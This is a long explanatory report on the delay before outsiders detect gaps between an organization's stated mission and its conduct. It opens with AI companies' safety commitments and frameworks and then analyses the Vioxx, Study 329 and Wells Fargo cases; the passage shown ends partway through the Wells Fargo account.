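# How long it takes outsiders to detect gaps between an AI organization's mission and its conduct

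## What a gap between mission and conduct is, and how its detection is timed

Many organizations tell the public what they aim to do and how they will do it. An AI company, for example, may say that it will test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A *gap* is a difference between such a statement and the organization's conduct. People inside the organization may know of a gap early, but outsiders often learn of it much later, and the delay varies a great deal from case to case. *Outsiders* are people without routine access to the organization's internal information, such as the press, regulators, donors and the public.

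The delay matters because outsiders keep acting on the statement. Donors give, people accept jobs, regulators decide whom to inspect, and legislators decide whether a voluntary promise makes a law unnecessary. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the safety promises that 16 companies made to the US government from 2023 onward. It warns that a public pledge can create an illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Nobody had set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

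A *frontier AI developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law, a company counts as one once it has begun to train a model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against risk management practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%.

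A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Delaware Code's chapter *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to report its progress to its stockholders, but not to the public, at least every two years.

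### Three kinds of gap

Some gaps stay unknown because the organization keeps its conduct secret. The evidence is in emails, test results or contracts that outsiders can't see until a leak, a lawsuit or an inspection reveals them. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a broken promise from one kept in private. One of the White House commitments was to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy a model. For 11 of the 16 companies, Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that the company had done any part of this. Some of the 11 may have kept the commitment without disclosing it, since companies have security reasons not to describe their defenses.

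Other gaps are visible in public records, but nobody recognizes them as a departure from the mission. Elon Musk's AI company xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It gave up that status in May 2024, and the change went into the records of Nevada's secretary of state, as the trade outlet MediaPost recounted in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. On May 5, 2025, Fortune (2025) still named xAI as an example of an AI company that had chosen the form. The television network CNBC reported the change later that year. Dropping a legal form is lawful and need not alter a company's daily conduct. But anyone who relied on xAI's status after May 2024 was mistaken, and could have found this out by searching the state's records.

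A company can also rewrite the commitment itself. Its conduct then matches the current text, and an outsider can detect the departure only by comparing that conduct with the older text. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new texts of two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August the commitment was gone. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version referred instead to "historical rates" and gave no number.

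A company may rewrite a commitment because it is retreating from it, because the first version was badly written, or because it wants a shorter public text while leaving its internal practice unchanged. Stelling and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot tell which of these has happened unless the company publishes its reason. They contrast both revisions with one by Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and published a long explanation. California's SB 53 now requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

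To establish fraud, a court normally has to find that someone made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care, and meant others to rely on it. A gap between mission and conduct can exist without a court finding or any particular state of mind. For example, California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore depart from its framework for a year, sincerely and reasonably report that it was complying, and not violate that prohibition. It might still breach the separate duty to comply with the framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

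### Decoupling and mission drift

Sociologists have an explanation for gaps that arise without anyone lying. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organization's formal structure (its departments, programs, policies and stated goals) from its daily work. They argued that organizations adopt much of this structure because funders, courts, professions and public opinion expect it, and having it brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps the work. For example, a bus company has to serve its required routes with or without passengers.

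Problems arise when general rules don't fit particular circumstances, or when two expectations contradict each other. An organization could then check its work closely against its rules, but in Meyer and Rowan's view this "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". It could also admit that the rules don't fit the work, but it would lose legitimacy. Usually it lets its rules and its work run separately, which they called *decoupling*. Managers delegate to professionals without looking too closely, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Goals become vague, and data on results disappear from view. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but try to ignore cure rates.

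Such an organization holds together because everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. Meyer and Rowan called this confidence "in no way fraudulent", and thought it might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. In their account, outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies also accept credentials and stated goals at face value, because doing so is more stable and more certain than inspecting. If that is right, some of the delay in finding a gap comes from the people who might have found it, and public evidence can go unexamined for a long time because nobody has much reason to look at it.

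That paper is theoretical and does not settle how often good faith is the true explanation. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without coordination from the top, the separation was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. A gap alone is therefore poor evidence of either deceit or innocence.

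Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had concentrated on the wrong form of decoupling. The familiar form is a gap between policy and practice, as when a developer promises to test every model before release but skips some. They thought a gap between means and ends, in which an organization faithfully carries out a policy that does little for its goal, was more common and did more damage. They expected such organizations to grow more complex, to reform themselves perpetually and often to divert resources from their core goals. For example, a developer might run every test it promised while the tests miss the danger they were meant to catch. An audit that checks only whether the company followed its procedures would pass this developer. Such a gap is also much harder to date, since the organization may never have departed from its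 stated policy.

*Mission drift* is a gradual shift in an organization's conduct away from its stated purpose, whether or not the wording of that purpose changes. An organization that has drifted must once have followed its stated purpose, which a decoupled organization may never have done.

### Five dates and two lags

Five dates describe the timing of a gap. Suppose an invented company, Northfield, announces in January 2020 that an independent laboratory will test each of its products before sale.

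| Date | Definition | Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The conduct first departs from the statement | March 2020: Northfield sells a product that no laboratory has tested |
| Insider knowledge | By this date, people inside demonstrably know of the departure | June 2020: the head of testing warns the chief executive by email |
| First outside signal | Evidence of the gap first becomes available to outsiders, whether or not anyone notices | September 2021: the laboratory's public accounts list fewer tests than Northfield has new products |
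| Public recognition | Several large news organizations report the gap, and the organization or an authority responds | February 2023: newspapers run the story and Northfield replies |
| Confirmation | A court, a regulator, an audit or the organization itself establishes the facts | November 2023: a regulator publishes its findings |

The *detection lag* is the time from onset to the first outside signal, here 18 months. The *recognition lag* is the time from that signal to public recognition, here 17 months. The *channel* is the route by which the gap became known, here a public filing.

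Northfield's gap took 35 months to surface, and the two lags that make up that total could have been shortened in different ways. Only inside access could have shortened the detection lag, which was the first 18 months. An inspector who saw the email in June 2020 would have cut it by 15 months. Shortening the recognition lag, the other 17 months, required no access, only a reader who compared the laboratory's accounts with Northfield's product list. At xAI, nearly all the delay was recognition lag. The company's change of status and the public record of it date from the same month, so the detection lag was close to zero, while the recognition lag was about a year or more, judging by Fortune's article.

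These dates sometimes fall close together. A leak to a newspaper can produce the first outside signal and public recognition within days of each other, and confirmation comes just as quickly if the organization admits the facts at once. Outsiders often learn last when insiders first knew, even though that date comes early, because the evidence tends to be internal messages that only a court or an investigator can force the organization to release.

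### Where the dating is weak

Onset is the date most open to dispute. Drift is gradual, so critics will usually date it from an early compromise, and the organization from the moment it formally changed course. When a commitment is rewritten, the date of the new text is often the best estimate an outsider can make, though the conduct may have changed months before. In such cases it is more honest to give a range than a single date, which makes the detection lag a range too.

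Hindsight affects how researchers date the first outside signal. Once everyone knows what Northfield did, the laboratory's accounts look like plain evidence, but in September 2021 they were one document among thousands. The harder a researcher searches the old record, the earlier the signal will seem to be. An earlier signal shortens the detection lag and lengthens the recognition lag by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

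Vague missions cause a different problem, because they give outsiders no definite standard for judging conduct. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies, since the original wording didn't specify how much a company had to do. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks are also vague. The frameworks describe tolerable risk with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions, and most promise only that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development. A developer can therefore keep that promise even if it considers pausing and then continues.

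The law on public benefit corporations leaves similar room. In Delaware, a director's decision about how to balance profit and public benefit stands if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares may sue to enforce the balance, though in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. Courts will therefore seldom confirm that such a company has abandoned its purpose, even when critics are sure it has. The breach of a narrow promise with a number or a deadline is far easier to date, so any collection of dated cases will lean toward such promises.

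The most serious weakness is that only discovered gaps can be dated. If a gap began ten years ago and is still unknown, its detection lag and recognition lag will total at least ten years, but it appears in no list of cases. Known cases therefore overrepresent short lags. This bias is worst for young organizations, because a company founded five years ago cannot yet have had a gap that took eight years to find. The average lag across known cases will be too short unless a statistical correction accounts for the missing ones.

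## Vioxx and Study 329 in the drug industry

In 1950 George W. Merck, head of the American drug company Merck, told an audience at the Medical College of Virginia that "medicine is for the people. It is not for the profits." He added that profits had always followed when the company remembered this. Merck still says its leaders and employees embrace this philosophy, which is too broad for anyone to date a breach of it precisely. But Merck also made specific public statements about the heart safety of its painkiller Vioxx, and court records show what its scientists were writing to each other at the time.

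### Vioxx from approval to withdrawal

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, while blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. Vioxx blocked only COX-2.

Merck knew of a theoretical risk before it launched Vioxx. In 1997, one of its trials found that the drug lowered the body's output of prostacyclin, which discourages blood clots, but not of thromboxane, which promotes them. Garret FitzGerald, the pharmacologist who led the trial, suggested that this imbalance might cause clots in susceptible people. Merck's outside scientific advisers thought the data justified more research but no conclusion. Investors later sued Merck for fraud, arguing that its statements had been misleading since the launch.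 Judge Chesler (2015) rejected that part of their claim in *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & “ERISA” Litigation*. He found that until March 2000, Merck had a hypothesis but no patient data linking Vioxx to heart trouble.

Merck scientists first saw the results of the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis received either Vioxx or naproxen, on March 9, 2000. The Vioxx patients had fewer serious stomach problems but five times as many heart attacks. That day Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, emailed colleagues that the heart events "are clearly there" and that the effect "is mechanism based as we worried it was".

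VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Within days Merck's scientists were discussing the second explanation, which became known as the naproxen hypothesis. They also checked the company's other trials and, by Merck's account, found no sign of extra risk. At a meeting on March 13, Scolnick thought nobody could tell which explanation was right.

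Merck announced the results in a press release on March 27. It said the naproxen patients had suffered significantly fewer clot-related events and attributed this to naproxen, but acknowledged that no earlier study had seen such an effect. Journalists and stock analysts reported both the finding and the lack of proof for Merck's explanation, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Reynolds* (2010).

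The next year, the outside cardiologists Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) took up the question in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, using data that drug companies had submitted to the FDA. In VIGOR, reviewers had confirmed serious clot-related events in 45 Vioxx patients and 20 naproxen patients. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the cardiologists used people given a placebo in four earlier trials of aspirin as a comparison. About 0.52% of those people had a heart attack each year, against 0.74% of the VIGOR patients on Vioxx. The cardiologists admitted that comparing different trials is always problematic and that rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk, and they called for a trial designed to settle the question.

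In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its promotional campaign "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings". The agency accepted the naproxen hypothesis as possible, but objected that Merck presented it without disclosing that it was unproven or that Vioxx itself might promote clots. Merck's share price fell 6.6% over several days and had recovered by October 1. In December Merck announced a large trial of heart risk, but dropped the plan in March 2002. Merck's staff had noted, among other drawbacks, that every participant would take aspirin, so the trial could not test FitzGerald's idea.

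The trial that ended Vioxx, APPROVe, compared the drug with placebo to see whether it prevented colon polyps. In September 2004, its safety board found more clot-related events in the Vioxx group than in the placebo group and unanimously recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30. More than 80 million people had taken it by then, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

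### The internal documents

On November 1, 2004, the Wall Street Journal published extracts from Merck's internal emails, including Scolnick's. The news service California Healthline summarized them in *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*. In 1997, one Merck official worried that a trial showing more clots with Vioxx than with aspirin would "kill the drug". A colleague, Alise Reicin, proposed leaving out people at high risk of heart disease so that a difference "would not be evident". The Journal also described a training document for sales staff, "Dodge Ball Vioxx", which listed doctors' likely questions about safety and gave the answer "DODGE!"

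Merck's general counsel, Kenneth Frazier, replied on November 12, California Healthline reported in *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*. He said Dodge Ball was a training game in which a team that drew a "dodge" card could pass on a question. He also said that Scolnick's email recorded first impressions, and that Merck had later found no increased risk in two placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients. His account of the email is plausible, since Scolnick wrote it on the day the results arrived. But it does not explain why Merck gave the public only one explanation two weeks after its research chief had considered both possible.

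A second set of documents concerned the VIGOR paper, which the New England Journal of Medicine had published in November 2000. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that the paper left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. Including them raises the Vioxx count from 17 to 20, compared with 4 on naproxen, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. A memo that lawyers subpoenaed showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The VIGOR authors replied that the heart attacks had happened after a cutoff date they had set in advance.

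The journal's editors learned of the missing cases in 2001, when the FDA released updated figures. Until November 2005, they assumed the authors had heard about the cases too late to include them. Only an internal document changed that view, although the figures had been public for four years.

### When the evidence was sufficient

Two research teams later used *cumulative meta-analysis* to estimate when the existing trials, taken together, would have revealed the risk. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate and gives more weight to the more informative ones. The cumulative version adds the trials in date order and recalculates the estimate after each one. The evidence counts as sufficient once chance is no longer a believable explanation for the combined result.

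Peter Jüni of the University of Berne and colleagues published the first of these analyses five weeks after the withdrawal, as KFF Health News reported in *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. They collected 18 randomized trials that compared Vioxx with placebo or another painkiller in a total of 25,273 patients. Each trial entered the calculation in the year its safety data first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal.

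Before VIGOR, the pooled trials included 5,193 patients and only 16 heart attacks, and they showed no clear difference in heart attack risk. VIGOR added 24 heart attacks. One more small trial brought the total to 44, and the p-value fell to 0.034. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.) By the end of 2000, the pooled trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Adding data from 2001 barely changed the estimate.

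This result depended heavily on VIGOR, so the team had to examine Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart. The relative risk was 2.93 in trials against naproxen and 1.04 in trials against placebo, which seems to favor Merck's explanation, but the placebo trials included too few heart attacks to rule out either a much lower risk or a tripled one. The team then pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen, which suggested that it cut the risk of a heart attack by about 14%. To account for a fivefold difference by itself, it would have had to cut the risk by 80%.

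In 2009, Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues pooled the 30 trials in which Merck had compared Vioxx with placebo rather than naproxen. They counted clot-related events and deaths from any cause among the 20,152 participants.

| Data up to | Relative risk on Vioxx | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93–5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00–1.96 | 0.05 |
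| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07–1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16–1.76 | below 0.001 |

Six of the trials were unpublished and came to light only through lawsuits. They held 36% of the patients studied in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, as MDedge, a medical news site, reported in *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*

Recalculating after every trial and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate above 5%, so the exact month in either analysis deserves little weight. But in both analyses the signal grew firmer as data accumulated, which false alarms tend not to do.

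Vioxx was on sale for 64 months. By Jüni's dating, there was sufficient evidence of harm after at most 19 months. For the other 45, that evidence was in FDA files, conference papers and journals, but nobody had pooled it. Ross's stricter test puts the date at June 2001, 39 months before the withdrawal, but outsiders could not have run that test at the time because Merck held much of the data.

Merck rejected both analyses. It said the first was neither comprehensive nor new and omitted two important studies, and it insisted that it had been vigilant. Merck's spokesman answered the second in a letter to the Irish Times. Rogers, in *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, pointed out that its authors were paid consultants to lawyers suing Merck. He objected that they had ignored a rigorous procedure for deciding which events were clots, and had counted electrocutions, infections and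 injuries. He wrote that Merck's own regularly updated analyses found no excess risk compared with placebo until APPROVe.

The conflict of interest was real and, according to MDedge, extended to every author. The electrocutions matter less, because in a randomized trial irrelevant events should occur about equally in both groups and so tend to hide a difference between them. Jüni's team, which had funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and declared no conflicts, also found that the risk was visible years before the withdrawal.

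The FDA also had much of this evidence. David Graham, an FDA researcher, estimated that Vioxx might have contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003, and complained that his supervisors had delayed the study, as KFF Health News reported in *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. Reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, the usual way to monitor drugs on sale, were even slower to reveal the problem. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that reports of heart attacks on Vioxx in the World Health Organization's database crossed the alert threshold only in the last quarter of 2004. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

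### The Vioxx timeline

Vioxx involved two gaps, one of which took outsiders much longer to detect. Outsiders could see that Merck promoted the drug one-sidedly by comparing its claims with its published numbers. They could not see that Merck's senior scientists had first blamed Vioxx for the heart results, because the company did not disclose it. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in 2010, when Merck argued that a group of investors had sued too late because the heart data and the FDA's warning were public by November 2001. The court allowed the suit, ruling that the deadline depended on when the investors could have discovered facts about Merck's state of mind.

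| | One-sided promotion | Scientists' private view |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | March 27, 2000: press release offers only the naproxen explanation | March 27, 2000: same press release |
| Insider knowledge | March 9–13, 2000: Scolnick's email and the meeting | March 9–13, 2000 |
| First outside signal | March 27, 2000: the heart data in the press release | November 1, 2004: Wall Street Journal publishes the emails |
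| Public recognition | September 21, 2001: FDA releases its warning letter | November 2004: Merck responds to the coverage |
| Confirmation | September 2001: the FDA's finding | November 12, 2004: Merck's general counsel explains the email |
| Detection lag | None | 55 months |
| Recognition lag | 18 months | Less than two weeks |
| Channel | The company's own disclosure, then a regulator | Journalists with internal documents |

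Merck denied misleading anyone. It later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits from 47,000 people, according to The New York Sun's *Key Events in the Saga of Vioxx*.

### Study 329

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat) on depressed adolescents. The trial, Study 329, assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo. Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective". By then SmithKline Beecham had merged into GlaxoSmithKline (GSK).

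Company staff had concluded otherwise three years earlier, acknowledging in an internal memo of October 1998 that the trial had not shown that the drug worked. They advised against asking regulators to approve it for adolescents, because having to state this on the label would be commercially unacceptable, and proposed managing the release of the data to limit the damage. The Canadian Medical Association Journal published the memo's contents in early 2004. GSK replied that the memo's conclusion was inappropriate and that the company had met its obligations to regulators.

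In June 2003, British regulators warned doctors not to treat depression in under-18s with paroxetine, after reviewing GSK's trial data. A year later, New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that the suit accused GSK of suppressing and misreporting trial data to make the drug falsely appear safe and effective for depressed children. GSK denied wrongdoing but settled within three months for $2.5 million and a promise to post its trial results online.

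Those summaries still left outsiders dependent on the company's classification of what had happened to each patient. In 2013 a group of researchers launched an initiative to restore abandoned and misreported trials. It asked sponsors to correct their own publications and offered to have independent teams do so if the sponsors declined. One team took on Study 329 and obtained access to GSK's records. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) appeared two years after the initiative began and 14 years after the original paper.

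"Restoring Study 329", a 2015 reanalysis of the trial's data, found no significant difference between paroxetine and placebo on any outcome the trial's designers had specified in advance. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (p = 0.20). Suicidal thoughts and behavior, and serious side effects generally, were more common among the patients on paroxetine.

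The finding about harm depended on the most detailed records, the original case report forms on which doctors had noted each patient's progress. The team read these forms for 34% of the patients and found that some events the company had filed under "mood lability" were suicidal. Its counts of such events are less certain than its finding on efficacy, because it didn't read every patient's forms and had to judge which events were suicidal. GSK responded that the results fitted the long-standing view that such drugs raise the risk of suicidal behavior in young people, and that labels had carried warnings for years. Doshi (2015), an editor at the BMJ, reported that the reanalysis revived calls to retract the 2001 paper.

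| Study 329 | |
|---|---|
| Onset | July 2001: the paper describes paroxetine as effective |
| Insider knowledge | October 1998: internal memo |
| First outside signal | June 2003: British regulators' warning |
| Public recognition | June 2004: New York's lawsuit and GSK's response |
| Confirmation | July 2012: GSK pleads guilty to promoting Paxil for under-18s; September 2015: independent reanalysis of the trial |
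| Detection lag | 23 months |
| Recognition lag | 12 months |
| Channel | Regulators' review of trial data, then a leaked memo and a lawsuit |

Staff knew the trial's result before anyone published the misleading account of it, so insider knowledge comes before onset in this case. Onset would be earlier if the long silence about the failed trial counted as a departure in itself.

### Trial registration and access to data

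In September 2004, the month of the Vioxx withdrawal, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if the sponsor had registered them publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law also required sponsors of many trials to post summary results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial's end.

Through registration, outsiders can learn that a trial exists and which outcomes its designers meant to measure. They would have learned of the six unpublished Vioxx trials, and readers of the 2001 paroxetine paper could have checked whether the reported outcomes were the planned ones. Registration would not have revealed Scolnick's email or a suicide attempt recorded under a vague heading. To find such an attempt, outsiders need individual patient records, and Le Noury and colleagues urged regulators to make access to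 data and protocols mandatory.

Because GSK had to post its trial results, *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could assess the drug from a complete set of the manufacturer's trials, published and unpublished. Earlier reviewers had relied on the trials that companies submitted to the FDA for a drug's initial approval.

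Sponsors have complied only partly with the 2007 law. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of the University of Oxford checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% by the time of the check. Evidence on antidepressants for adolescents is still hard to use. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched for trials up to April 2026 and describes the evidence as sparse, with inconsistent outcome data and incomplete reporting of harms.

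## Wells Fargo and Wirecard in finance

Critics of Merck and GSK had to wait for leaks or subpoenas to see internal documents, but bank examiners read a bank's internal reports as part of their job. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, knew by January 2010 of hundreds of complaints that Wells Fargo employees were cheating to meet sales targets, yet they did not examine the bank's sales practices until 2015. In Germany, the payments company Wirecard survived for more than a year after a newspaper published evidence of forged contracts, while the regulator pursued the newspaper's reporters.

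### Wells Fargo's values and its sales targets

Wells Fargo describes its vision as satisfying customers' financial needs and helping them succeed financially, and the first of its five values is "what's right for customers". In a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *In defense of Wells Fargo*, its head of communications wrote that the bank's interest lay in customers receiving only products they needed and that its success "should never come at the expense of a customer" (Suris, 2013).

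Branch staff worked to a different standard. Executives ran a campaign called "Going for Gr-Eight" to get every household to hold eight of the bank's products. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors produced with a law firm, headquarters set goals that it expected only half the regions to meet, and ranked districts against each other every day. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day earned a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 earned $800. Staff who cheated blamed pressure from managers more often than the bonus, since missing the target could mean a bad review or dismissal.

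Some Wells Fargo employees opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for. New accounts counted for more if they had money in them, so some employees also moved customers' money into the new accounts without permission. The bank called this simulated funding.

### Warnings inside the bank

In the summer of 2002, Wells Fargo's investigators found that almost all the staff at a Colorado branch had been gaming a sales campaign. Most people at the bank remembered the staff claiming false credit for referrals, but they had also issued debit cards without customers' consent. Firing everyone involved would have removed most of the branch's tellers and bankers, so the bank obtained an exception from the insurer that covered it against dishonest employees. It also set up a task force, which decided on better training and strict punishment.

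By 2004 the investigators expected 680 such cases a year, up from 63 in 2000. That August, one of their managers wrote in a report that employees cheated because they felt they could not meet their goals otherwise and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The report recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals, and cited two other banks that had fired far fewer people after changing theirs. The report went to the chief auditor and the personnel staff of the retail bank. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, received a separate memo that omitted the report's contents. But she had already warned John Stumpf, later the chief executive, in an email that year that rewarding daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

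Allegations of sales misconduct at Wells Fargo rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The bank fired about 1% of its retail staff each year for such misconduct. When Stumpf saw that figure in November 2013, he and Tolstedt took it as good news because it seemed to show that nearly all employees followed the rules. But the 1% included only employees the bank had caught, and it caught more each year.

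Wells Fargo's internal auditors rated the bank's systems for detecting sales misconduct "Effective" in 2011 and 2013 because the bank investigated violations and dismissed the people responsible. They considered the causes of misconduct to be someone else's responsibility. A 2012 audit of branch pay found the bonus plans adequately balanced, but the auditors had read the plans without interviewing any bankers about how they worked in practice.

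### What the regulator knew

The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) describes a meeting on January 13, 2010, at which examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints of staff gaming the bonus plans. She replied that the number was high because the culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had asked for an analysis of the risk or looked for the cause themselves.

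*Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), an audit by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, traces the complaints to the bank's own hotline, EthicsLine, whose figures OCC examiners read in internal reports. The hotline produced 667 cases of alleged sales violations in 2009, and by the end of that year 242 employees had been fired or had resigned for gaming the bonus plans.

Examiners continued to notice the problem but did not pursue it. In September 2010 they recorded that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal. They planned a 66-day review of staff pay for 2011, then replaced it with a 20-day review of how the bank's auditors covered pay. In 2013 they briefly reviewed the branch bonus program. In January 2014 they wrote to the bank that nothing in the program would encourage aggressive selling, although the Los Angeles Times had already published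 two articles to the contrary.

The examiners gave Treasury OIG several explanations. They were short-staffed and busy with two enforcement orders, one on money laundering and the other on mortgage foreclosures. They focused on what might make a bank fail, and deposit accounts had never done that. Wells Fargo had a good reputation, and its managers' answers had seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed". They said the press often got such stories wrong, and that the 30 dismissals reported in the newspaper articles were trivial at a bank with about 200,000 employees.

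Some of this is fair, since banks were recovering from a financial crisis and regulators had to set priorities. But the OCC had instructed examiners in its own handbook to run some tests even in areas they considered low-risk. Following a sample of complaints back to the customers would have taken little effort. The bank's reputation was also a poor reason to trust its explanation, because the complaints were evidence about whether it deserved that reputation.

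### What happened to employees who used the hotline

In 2011 Claudia Ponce de Leon, a Wells Fargo branch manager in Pomona, California, called EthicsLine to report that bankers under her were opening fake accounts. The bank fired her three weeks later. It accused her of excessive drinking and other misconduct, but American Banker reported that federal investigators found no evidence for these accusations. She complained to the Labor Department that December. Nearly five years later, her lawyer said investigators had still not interviewed her, according to Fortune's *Wells Fargo Employees Have a History of Suing the Bank* (2016). In July 2017 the department ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500, though the bank could still appeal. The U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower* says her reports of unauthorized accounts were a contributing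 factor in her dismissal.

Bill Bado, a Wells Fargo banker in Pennsylvania, called the bank's ethics hotline and in September 2013 emailed the personnel department about orders to enroll customers without their knowledge. The bank fired him eight days later for lateness. *I called the Wells Fargo ethics line and was fired* (Egan, 2016) cites a former personnel official who said managers would watch people who complained until they found a fault, such as arriving two minutes late. NPR (2016) interviewed a former employee who had called the hotline repeatedly and could not find work at another major bank after Wells Fargo recorded her firing in a national database.

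The bank replied that it did not tolerate retaliation. Fortune (2017) reported that in January 2017 the bank's new chief executive, Tim Sloan, acknowledged evidence that some callers might have suffered it. By that April, the directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation, but their review was unfinished, and only three of the 11 former employees they approached agreed to talk. A judge also dismissed the claims of Yesenia Guitron, who had sued over her firing in 2010, ruling that the bank was justified because she had missed her sales quotas and refused to meet with management. Such cases are hard to judge from outside, since an employee who refuses to cheat will often miss the quota too.

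### From a tip to a settlement

In 2013 Wells Fargo began looking for simulated funding and fired a group of employees in southern California. One of them contacted the Los Angeles Times. On October 2 an editor passed the tip to reporter Scott Reckard, who published a short article on the dismissals. The bank's head of security, Michael Bacon, recalled telling his boss that the article was "not false and not an exaggeration", according to American Banker. A senior executive wrote to Sloan, then the finance chief, that she hoped the story would not become national.

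Reckard published a longer investigation on December 21. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he had interviewed three dozen current and former employees across the country and found several lawsuits. One case involved a homeless woman whose six accounts cost her $39 a month. Suris wrote his letter in reply, objecting that the newspaper had portrayed a culture that contradicted what the bank stood for.

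That same month, two executives paused the monitoring that had led to the dismissals. They later testified that they did not want to keep firing people without understanding why they cheated. Bacon thought the pause amounted to deliberately ignoring the misconduct. When the monitoring resumed in July 2014, it flagged only the worst offenders, although about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding.

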